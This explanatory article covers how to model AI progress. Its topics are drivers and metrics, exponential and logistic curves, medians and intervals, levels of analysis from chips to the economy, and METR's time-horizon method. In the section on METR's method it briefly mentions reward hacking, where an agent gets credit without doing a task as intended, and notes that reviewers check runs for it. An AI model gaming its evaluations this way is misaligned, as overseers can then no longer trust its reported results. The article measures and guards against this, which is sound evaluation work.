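# Building detailed models of AI progress: levels of analysis, metrics and confidence intervals

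## What a model of AI progress contains

A model of AI progress is an explicit account of how and why the abilities of artificial intelligence systems change over time. It relates some measure of ability to causes such as hardware spending or research effort, and uses that relation to make a forecast. Published forecasts of human-level AI run from the late 2020s to the middle of the century. Some of that spread comes from differing definitions. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and the researchers checked, found that people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions. An explicit model lets others find the source of such a disagreement.

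A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system.

The subject has become pressing in 2026 because AI is improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports both trends for abilities useful in AI research. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Developers and regulators also base decisions on such measurements. Under safety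 frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, certain dangerous abilities trigger stricter precautions, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a system predicts text, as a basis for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the proposal in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and calls perplexity a good candidate for one such metric.

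### Static and dynamic accounts

A dynamic model of AI progress includes time or effort as a variable and tries to represent how the field got to its present point. A static evaluation describes one system at one time. If a system scores 62% on a programming benchmark in March, for example, we can't predict from that score alone what the best system will score next March. A series of such scores over several years is more useful because it gives a trend, but a trend line doesn't include the causes of progress. We therefore can't use it alone to estimate how much the trend would change if the money ran out or a company doubled its research staff.

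The distinction comes from Brundage (2015), *Modeling Progress in AI*. Brundage argued that people then debating mass unemployment and an "intelligence explosion", a rapid series of improvements to AI made by AI systems, relied on theories of progress that they rarely specified in enough detail to test. The existing literature on evaluating AI was static and aimed mostly at spurring progress on particular benchmarks. It contained little about how benchmarks relate to one another or what drives scores up.

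Brundage found the same fault in theories of automation. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, for instance, had named social intelligence, creativity, and perception and manipulation as the bottlenecks that would protect some work from machines over the next two decades. Such a list may be right when written, but it contains no variable that could explain how creativity might stop being a bottleneck.

### The parts

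Here is about the smallest possible dynamic model, with invented numbers. The best AI system today can complete programming tasks that take a skilled person one hour. Training compute grows fourfold a year, and each fourfold increase triples the length of task that the best system can complete. In two years, the best system will complete tasks that take a skilled person 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 hours. The modeller thinks the true multiplier could be anything from 2 to 4, so the forecast ranges from 4 to 16 hours.

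This example has all the parts of a larger model. Task length is the outcome metric, the quantity whose progress the model describes. Training compute is a driver, something that causes the outcome to change. An equation connects them, and its parameter values are the multiplier of 3 and the fourfold annual growth. The range from 2 to 4 expresses the uncertainty. If compute growth slows so that a fourfold increase takes two years, the forecast drops to 3 hours, with a range of 2 to 4 hours. Extending a line through past task lengths could not have produced this new forecast, because the line does not include compute.

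Each part can go wrong separately. For the outcome metric, "the best system" is vague. Brundage preferred the plural "states of the art", since the same algorithm gets different results on an ordinary home computer and on the world's largest cluster, and the choice among such levels and units of analysis depends on the purpose.

The drivers he proposed were hardware, human research effort and the supply of data, and these interact. Faster hardware lets researchers run existing algorithms at a larger scale and try more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. The multiplier of 3 in the toy model combines these two effects, which is harmless until one of them changes and the multiplier becomes misleading.

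Parameter values have to come from data, and there was little of it in 2015. Brundage cited a 2013 analysis by Katja Grace, which found across several domains that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware, a wide range for a central parameter. His own paper argued for a research programme and sketched what the equations would need to contain, but did not fit any.

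### Reasons to build one

The obvious use of such a model is to predict when something will happen. Brundage drew three other reasons for building one from the literature on technology forecasting: it makes assumptions explicit so that people can scrutinize them, stimulates creative thinking about the future, and helps people make better decisions in the present. His example was a model that gives a plausible order in which tasks will become easy to automate. A government could use that order to plan its training schemes even without dates.

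The first of those reasons has held up best. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI "takeoff" follows what happens as AI systems start to do AI research, and Sarma and colleagues judge that its main contribution was to make explicit the assumptions that any prediction requires. Beliefs about the speed of automation largely determine whether a person expects a gradual or a sudden transition, so two people who disagree about which decade it will happen in can discuss the speed of automation instead.

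The case for using models to guide decisions is more conditional. A bare forecast, such as a 20% chance of some event, is of little help to an official who wants to know whether a given policy would change that probability. A model can help only if the policy acts on one of its drivers. The toy model above can clearly represent a cap on training compute, but it has no driver that a rule about who may use the finished systems would act on.

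The dates still have some value. In the forecasting studies that Brundage reviewed, quantitative technology forecasts generally did better than qualitative ones, and AI predictions based on models generally did better than those based on intuition. Short-range forecasts also did better than long-range ones, which is a reason for caution about most of the dates people care about.

### From proposal to test

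Five years after Brundage's paper, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Forecasting AI Progress* that modelling AI progress "has seen few efforts", and set out a research agenda for the field. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of everyone's answers and then give ratings. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part and 12 scored the resulting questions from 1 to 5.

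The experts rated how best to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question, at 4.62. "How can we model AI progress?" got 3.76 for importance, slightly below the average of 3.83, and was also below average for feasibility. Only eight or nine people scored each of these questions, so small gaps mean nothing, but the experts clearly considered checking forecasts more important than building elaborate models to produce them. Among methods, they gave the highest importance to hybrids of statistics and human judgement.

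The agenda also separated indicators, which are variables with past data that a forecaster can extrapolate, from targets, which are the outcomes to be forecast and must be defined clearly enough for people to agree later on whether they happened. The two coincided in its main example of a successful forecast. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. "Human-level AI" lacks the agreed rating scale and obvious human benchmark that chess has, and the agenda suggested that this may be why most earlier forecasts of it had done badly.

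By 2026, some models of AI progress were specific enough to be proved wrong. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, maintains one with a probability distribution over its parameter values. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

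They said publicly that the model had missed the new estimate, discarded the simulated histories that did not match it, and looked for the faulty part of the model, but reached no strong conclusion about which part it was. This is what Brundage had asked for. The test was imperfect, though, because the estimate itself may change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

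### Growth curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The usual way to express the speed is the doubling time, d. Starting from H₀, the quantity after a time t is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

METR (2026) reports that the length of task that leading systems can complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in a year. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra made this calculation in January 2026, when the best system managed tasks of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a little under two doublings a year gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December.

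On an ordinary chart most of an exponential curve is invisible. If the vertical axis is 10 centimetres tall and runs from 0 to 1,000 minutes, growth from 1 minute to 10 takes up less than a millimetre. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal ratios, so that 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 get a third of the height each. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, and a change in the doubling time becomes a visible bend. (Equal space does not mean equal difficulty: Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for AI systems than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.)

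The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes a bend of this kind in 2024, when the doubling time for task length fell from around seven months to around three and a half. It argues that the slope matters more than whether the latest system is at 12 hours or 16. The arithmetic supports this, since growth from 12 hours to 16 takes less than three months even at the slower rate. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies task length by about 11 and the faster rate by about 116.

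Benchmark scores cannot grow exponentially for long, because they are capped at 100%. Modellers often use a logistic curve for them, an S-shape with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where t₀ is the time at which the score reaches 50% and k sets the steepness. On this curve, the odds (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) double at a steady pace. If the odds start at 1 to 64 and double every three months, the score is 1.5% at the start, 11% after nine months, 50% after eighteen, 89% after twenty-seven and 98.5% after thirty-six.

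Someone who had seen only the first nine months could easily have taken this for exponential growth, which would have reached 12% instead of 11%. By month eighteen, the exponential forecast would be 98%, while the true score would be 50%. Near the top of the curve, the score saturates. In the last nine months, the odds improve eightfold, as they do in any other nine-month period, but the score rises by less than ten points.

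### Medians and intervals

An uncertain forecast is a spread of probabilities, which can be summarized by its mode or its median. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 25% in 2028, 20% in 2029 and 15% in 2030, with the other 30% spread thinly over later years. The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median, the first year by which the total probability reaches 50%, is 2029. Forecasts of AI milestones tend to have a long tail of late dates, which pulls the median later than the mode, so a forecaster can call 2028 the most likely year and still think the milestone will probably arrive later.

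The same happens with quantities. Cotra raised the figure of just under 20 hours to a median of 24 because recent growth had looked faster than the long trend. Cotra also gave a 20% chance of a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40. A lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic axis) fits those numbers well and peaks at about 17 hours.

A confidence interval is a range computed from data by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, commonly 95%. A prediction interval is meant to contain a future observation, so it is wider. For example, a fitted trend might put the typical leading system at 20 hours next December, with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 26 hours. If individual systems scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the 95% prediction interval for the next one runs from about 10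 to 42 hours. With enough data, the confidence interval would shrink almost to nothing, but the scatter would keep the prediction interval nearly this wide.

Even a measurement of an existing system can have a wide confidence interval. A few weeks after Cotra's January forecast, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the system had nearly saturated the tests. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours covers only 60% of the probability. Assuming a lognormal distribution, the matching 95% range is roughly 8 to 75 hours, which is still proportionally narrower than METR's interval. A forecast of what METR will measure has to allow for METR's measurement error as well as uncertainty about future progress, so Cotra's range was probably too narrow.

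## Choosing a level of analysis

Cotra's forecast for December 2026 was about the length of task that a single AI system can complete. A forecaster could instead have asked how much faster programmers would work by then, or how much companies would earn by selling AI. These questions belong to different levels of analysis, meaning the kind of thing whose progress a model describes. Within a level, the modeller also has to choose a unit of analysis, the exact object to measure, such as one system on a fixed budget. The choice of level matters a lot in late 2026 because measurements at different levels give very different impressions of how far AI has come.

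### From computer chips to the economy

Inputs are the computing power, data and research labour that go into AI systems. They change first, since companies order chips and hire researchers long before the resulting systems exist, and they help show whether the causes of progress are still growing. However, a count of chips doesn't measure how well companies used them, and it depends on which models the modeller includes. In August 2026 OpenAI put new security restrictions on its Astra model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads it covers, but that increased use by other models offset about 85% of the fall. A modeller who counted only Astra's chips would have recorded a large fall when the total changed little.

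Prediction error, or loss, can be measured while a system is still in training. A language model learns by predicting the next token, or piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity, the measure Pachocki proposed, is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

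Loss is useful for checking whether a training run is on track, because it falls smoothly and small differences are detectable. But it is an average over all tokens, most of which have little effect on whether an answer is right. Suppose ten tokens in a thousand decide whether a proof works, and a new model gives each of those ten a probability of 90%, up from 10% in the old model. Loss falls by 10 × ln 9 / 1,000, or 0.022, and perplexity by about 2%, but the chance of getting all ten right rises from almost zero to about a third. Pretraining loss also leaves out what developers add later through reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

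Scores on particular tasks measure narrow abilities, such as fixing bugs in a certain kind of program, and testers can get them within days of a release. These scores are misleading when developers train on similar tasks, because the score can then rise faster than the system's usefulness for anything else.

To measure abilities that apply across tasks, researchers pool many results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon comes from a curve relating each agent's success to the time human experts need for a task. A capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. These measures help show whether AI in general is improving faster than before, and they stay useful for longer than any one benchmark. They work best if abilities rise together, because a system that has improved enormously at programming and not at all at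 planning can get the same index score as one that has improved moderately at both.

At the level of people working with AI, researchers usually measure uplift, the ratio of the time people need without a tool to the time they need with it. Employers deciding what to buy need this number, which includes the time spent writing instructions and checking the output. Results tend to arrive late because researchers have to recruit people and wait for them to do the work, and by then a newer system is often on sale.

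The speed of research inside an AI company is evidence about whether AI is accelerating its own development. It may change before any public product does, but outsiders rarely see data on it, and the activities that are easy to count are only loosely related to progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) sorts its measures into inputs (such as the use of agents), process (such as researchers' opinions of the tools) and outputs (including lines of code, experiments and a capability index).

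Economic output usually responds last. Brundage pointed out that a model at this level has to include both the supply of AI and the demand for it, meaning what kinds of system customers will accept, at what price and with what reliability. Companies that fear lawsuits may not buy a system that beats people in almost every case but fails disastrously in the rest. For jobs that involve handling objects, the cost of robotic hardware matters too. Because wages vary from place to place, the same software could replace workers in one country and not in another. Output is the right thing to model for questions about growth and employment, but it might not reflect a jump in ability until years later.

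### The purpose and the unit

Brundage's rule was to choose the level of analysis that suits the model's purpose. In 2007, for example, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a universal measure of intelligence that scores an agent on how well it does across all possible environments. Brundage thought the measure was elegant and well justified, but not ideal for economic questions. Many of those environments don't matter to any business, and a system that can handle only a narrow range of them may still be very profitable.

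The other rule was to state the unit, which includes the amount and skill of human help as well as the hardware. Counting human help means there are still more "states of the art". All else being equal, a result represents more progress if an ordinary user can get it than if a graduate student has to adapt the algorithm to each new subject. Brundage's example was DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play a wide range of Atari games without anyone adjusting its settings for each one. When a person steers an agent to a better result than either could reach alone, that is also progress, but in the combined human-machine system.

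The level of analysis can greatly change an agent's measured success rate. OpenAI reported in September that, over six months, more than half of its agents' successes on tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If the agents succeeded at, say, 60% of these tasks, they succeeded without help at fewer than 30%, and either number would be a fair measure of how well the agents do.

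Budgets vary just as widely. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth were each using more than $7,000. A modeller might report the best result at any price, the best for less than a human would cost, the best without help, or the best from a system that the public can buy. These measures may follow different trends, so a chart that switches between them can show a false jump.

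### The integration problem

Brundage illustrated the choice of level with a customer service worker whose job requires both language and perception. If one AI system were impressive at language and another at perception, charts of the two abilities would look encouraging to someone who wanted to automate the job. But the charts would not show whether anyone could combine the abilities in a single system. A model of AI progress needs a separate estimate of how hard that would be.

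Many jobs are like this. The economist David Autor uses the term "bundling" for cases where one person provides several services at once, such as delivering food and being sociable with the customer. Even if combining abilities adds no difficulty, a system that is reliable at each part of a job can often fail at the whole. If a job has five parts, failures are independent, and any failure ruins the whole, then a system that does each part correctly 90% of the time completes the job 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. At 95% per part the figure is 77%, and it takes 99% per part to reach 95%. Brundage suggested adding interaction terms to such a calculation, positive where one ability helps another and negative where combining them reduces performance. Psychologists had already used positive interactions to explain why people's abilities tend to be positively correlated.

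General-purpose systems that handle text, speech and images have since removed much of the obstacle in the original example, but the problem persists in work with more steps. At OpenAI, a new idea has to go through design, evaluation, testing at scale and a search for bugs before it can enter a main training run, and a failure at any step can delay the rest.

The steps are also at very different stages of automation. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from the company's November figures that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The two rates average 52%, which is far from either. A project that needed one task of each kind would succeed about 20% of the time, again assuming independent failures.

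### Checkable tasks and tasks that need judgement

A similar unevenness appears between tasks whose results a computer can check and tasks that need judgement. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's time horizon measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of the tasks that need judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, AI systems scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with humans'.

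Some of the abilities METR measured were still improving exponentially. But the systems were worse than humans at scoring the philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The designs did improve somewhat over the year. METR rated newer systems such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". That rating is slightly at odds with the finding that no design was useful, but the best designs are probably now almost good enough for METR to want them.

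Nobody can derive a doubling time from these grades, because they are coarse, reflect the taste of one organisation's staff, and have no natural unit, such as hours, for measuring the distance between them. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish. A modeller who includes judgement will need to use a much wider range for it than for programming.

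One explanation for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, fits this account. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. It found no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, where the systems had no external tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models arrived, so it could easily have missed a change.

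The explanation may also be too simple. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several hypotheses about which properties of a task make it easy for AI, and found little or no support for any of them in METR's data. Its author attributed this mostly to the dataset and the method, but became more doubtful that simple, measurable properties can describe where AI is strong. METR has offered two explanations for why agents do better on MirrorCode, another set of programming tasks, than on its main suite: the MirrorCode tasks have precise, checkable specifications, and AI companies may already be training on similar tasks. These explanations lead to different forecasts. If checkability matters most, AI's judgement could lag for a long time, but if the difference comes only from what companies have trained on, they could train on something else.

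OpenAI found in September that use of its agents had grown in every category of research work, but high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of their output. This lag matters for a model of AI research because somebody has to decide what to work on.

### Task lengths inside the companies

AI companies have begun to publish data on how well their agents do their staff's real work. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, whose tasks were less difficult and easier to check. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found that AI was automating some components of AI research, with humans still involved, but was not significantly speeding up the whole process.

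Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data of this kind contradict the best-known forecasts. Using an 80% success standard, Naam compared the companies' internal time horizons with benchmark horizons estimated from a capability index. For the same models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading edge of the field on 1 September 2026, the index implied a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, which works out to about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which works out to about 9 minutes. By the same standard, *AI 2027*, a scenario by members of the AI Futures Project, was 111 and 114 times too high.

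Part of this comes from the choice of units. The ratio for OpenAI grows fourfold, from 33 to 133, when the comparison moves from the same models to the leading edge of the field. That increase has nothing to do with how messy real work is, so the ratio to explain is 33.

The main reply is that the two horizons describe different populations of tasks. Benchmark tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear instructions and no need to know an existing codebase, while an employee's request may depend on last week's meeting. The task times also come from different sources. Human contractors provided many of METR's, while OpenAI's September report used an AI classifier to estimate how long a human would take. An employee who knows the code might spend 12 minutes on a job that would take a contractor hours, so a 12-minute internal task may be much harder than a 12-minute benchmark task.

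Naam's critics also brought up impossible tasks, which can shorten an 80% horizon surprisingly sharply. Suppose that an agent's odds of success on any feasible task are 8 divided by the task's length in hours, so it succeeds 50% of the time at 8 hours and 80% of the time at 2 hours. Now suppose that 15% of the requests it gets are impossible, perhaps because the data don't exist. To succeed at 80% of all requests, it must succeed at 94% of the feasible ones, which requires odds of 16 to 1 and limits it to 30-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon has fallen by a factor of four with no change in ability, while its 50% horizon has fallen only from 8 hours to 5.6. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. People have completed the tasks in METR's suite, so few of them should be impossible.

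OpenAI's own numbers have roughly this shape. Success falls gently, from 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, a more than tenfold increase in length. This suggests that many failures on short tasks have causes other than length.

Naam's claim about growth is harder to answer. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than the extrapolations did. A fixed penalty for missing context or a constant share of impossible requests would shorten the horizon without changing how fast it grows, so neither would explain the slower growth. A change in the mix of requests could explain it. In September OpenAI reported that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks than before, and these may be harder than their length suggests. Four months is also a short period for estimating a growth rate.

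For planning work, then, Naam is largely right. A manager who handed over three days of ordinary work unsupervised because of a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours would probably regret it. The internal data are weaker evidence that the benchmark trend is wrong for benchmark tasks. To find out how much of the gap comes from the tasks and how much from the way human time is measured, a company could have employees and outside contractors do the same random sample of its internal tasks, and time both groups.

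### Developers and research teams

METR has also run the best-known trials of people working with AI. In the original trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The AI systems of early 2025 slowed them down by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. Time horizons were growing quickly in the same period, so a modeller who inferred the effect from a benchmark would have got even its direction wrong.

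METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a larger repeat of the trial, with around 40 developers and 300 completed tasks by that point. In contrast to the original trial's result, METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, concludes that more recent systems probably speed developers up materially, but also that the trial's design had become unreliable.

Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. This biases the measured speed-up downwards. For example, if a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five and make no difference to the others, the true average with AI is 45 minutes, a speed-up of 1.33. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI helps with, the average for the remaining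 seven is 51 minutes, and the measured speed-up is 1.17.

The other difficulty is that many developers now run several agents at once, on different tasks. If three tasks run in parallel and each takes an hour and a half instead of an hour, timing any one task shows a 50% slowdown, even though the developer finishes two tasks an hour instead of one.

A newer design avoids some of this by having everyone do the same task with AI. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic systems, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Nobody had to work without AI, and nobody could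 hold back a favourite task. But the ratio compares two AI systems, so it doesn't measure the speed-up over working without AI. It also comes from one task with an easily measured result, the kind on which AI tends to do best.

Speeding up individual researchers doesn't necessarily speed up their team by the same amount. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human labour. It was also running more experiments per researcher than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too. The company doesn't expect overall progress to grow as fast as these numbers, because the work that agents can't do takes up a growing share of researchers' effort. If coding and experiments take 60% of a project's time, and AI makes them four times as fast, the project takes 0.4 + 0.15 =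 0.55 of its former time and goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding and experiments took no time at all, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast.

An outsider can also approach the question by looking at results. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR derived the 1.9 figure from AECI, a benchmark measure for Anthropic's models. METR had no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration. An index of finished systems can rise faster for other reasons, including more chips, so it measures research speed only indirectly. Anthropic redacted most of the more direct evidence from METR's assessment. Google's finding of no significant end-to-end acceleration need not conflict with this, because it concerns a different company and the research process itself.

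### Matching questions to levels

| Question | Level | What to state about the unit | When it shows change | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the causes of progress still growing? | Inputs | Whose chips, data and staff, and for which models | Earliest, often before training starts | Leaves out how well anyone uses them |
| Is a training run going to plan? | Prediction error | Which text, and at what stage of training | During training | A small change in the average can hide a large change in ability |
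| Can AI do this particular task? | Task scores | System, tools, budget, human help | Around release | Developers may have trained on similar tasks |
| Is AI in general improving faster? | Abilities across tasks | Same model or best available, and 50% or 80% success | Around release | Hides uneven abilities, and favours checkable work |
| Will this tool help my staff? | People working with AI | Who, on which tasks, compared with which alternative | Months after release | Participants withhold tasks, and tools change during the study |
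| Is AI speeding up its own development? | Research speed inside a company | Which company, and activity or results | Possibly before public release, but mostly in private | Code and experiments can multiply while other steps hold up progress |
| What will happen to jobs and growth? | Economic output | Which industry and country, at what wages | Last, perhaps by years | Mixes ability with demand, price and reliability |

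## Measuring task difficulty in human working time

Pooling results from many different tasks requires a common scale of difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) measures difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete a task, and bases METR's time horizon on this measure. The unit is easy to grasp because most people know roughly what an hour of work is. It also has no upper limit, because there is always a longer task.

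### From timed people to a horizon

METR begins with self-contained tasks that a program can score, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. It pays skilled people to do them as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools the AI agents will get. According to METR, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average. A task typically gets about four attempts.

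METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of the n times). For times of 1, 3 and 9 hours, the geometric mean is 3 hours, while the ordinary average is 4.3. The geometric mean suits a scale on which ratios matter, because someone three times slower than usual raises it by the same factor as someone three times faster lowers it. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

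METR then connects each AI system to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and uses a separate set of practice tasks to find and fix obvious problems. The resulting agent attempts every test task six times, within limits on time and the amount of text it can process. People review suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit without doing the task as intended. METR then has a human time t for each task and a record of the agent's successes and failures.

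It then fits a logistic curve to each agent's record:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t))),

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and log is the natural logarithm. The fitting procedure looks for the values of h and b that make the observed results most probable. It gives less weight to tasks from large families, since similar tasks tend to succeed or fail together. A task in a family of nine gets 1/√9, or a third, of the weight of a task with no relatives, so the family as a whole counts three times as much as a single task instead of nine times.

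The curve is easier to understand as a statement about odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^b.

When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope b controls how quickly success falls on longer tasks. If b is 1, a task twice as long has half the odds of success. If b is 0.6, its odds are about a third lower. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b).

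For p = 80%, the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. A system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of 12 hours × 0.25 = 3 hours. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 12 hours × 0.25^1.67, or about 71 minutes.

| Success rate | Horizon if b = 0.6 | Horizon if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes | 3 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 80 minutes |
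| 99% | 20 seconds | 7 minutes |

At 50%, the bracket equals 1 and the slope drops out, which is a good reason to use 50% as the headline figure. Two systems with the same headline horizon can have 99% horizons that differ twentyfold. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. If the marking program were faulty on 2% of tasks, even a perfect system could not reach 99%.

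METR's original method fits a separate slope for each agent. In a research note for METR, Alexander Barry found that a single slope for all agents better predicted results on unseen tasks. A shared slope makes every agent's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the two must grow at the same rate. METR has found very similar trends for the two horizons even with separate slopes.

### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

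A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a person would take, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

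The 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and a model's chance of success on most individual tasks is well above or below it. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters to a user deciding whether to try again after a failure. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, two attempts would produce at least one success on 75% of tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, and assuming a 50% chance per attempt on the mixed third, two attempts would do so on about 58%.

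The same unevenness probably affects the slope. According to METR, longer tasks are harder because agents have more trouble stringing actions together than performing any single one. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest version of this in 2025, in which an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human-equivalent work. The probability of success would then fall exponentially with task length, p = 2^(−t/h), where t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon. A 12-hour horizon at 50% would imply 3.9 hours at 80%, but a slope of 0.6 gives a much shorter 80% horizon. Such a shallow curve makes sense if tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so that an agent reliably fails some short tasks and reliably completes some long ones.

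A 12-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do every job with 12-hour assignments. METR timed people who were new to the project, and it thinks experts doing equivalent work in their own jobs would probably be faster. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. METR's agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when they were scored on the quality of the whole result instead of by an automatic test.

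### The task suites

The 170 tasks in METR's original suite were single-step computer operations from SWAA, software tasks from HCAST, and AI research engineering tasks from RE-Bench. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228 in 79 families. METR also revised 53 of the tasks it kept. Many of the old tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy route to reward hacking.

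These changes shifted the measured horizons of unchanged systems. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributed most of the movement to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs. It thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. A horizon must therefore be stated with the population of tasks it refers to. In the formal definition by Drew Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, p(t) is the average success rate on tasks of length t drawn from a specified distribution, and the horizon is the length at which that average falls to the chosen level.

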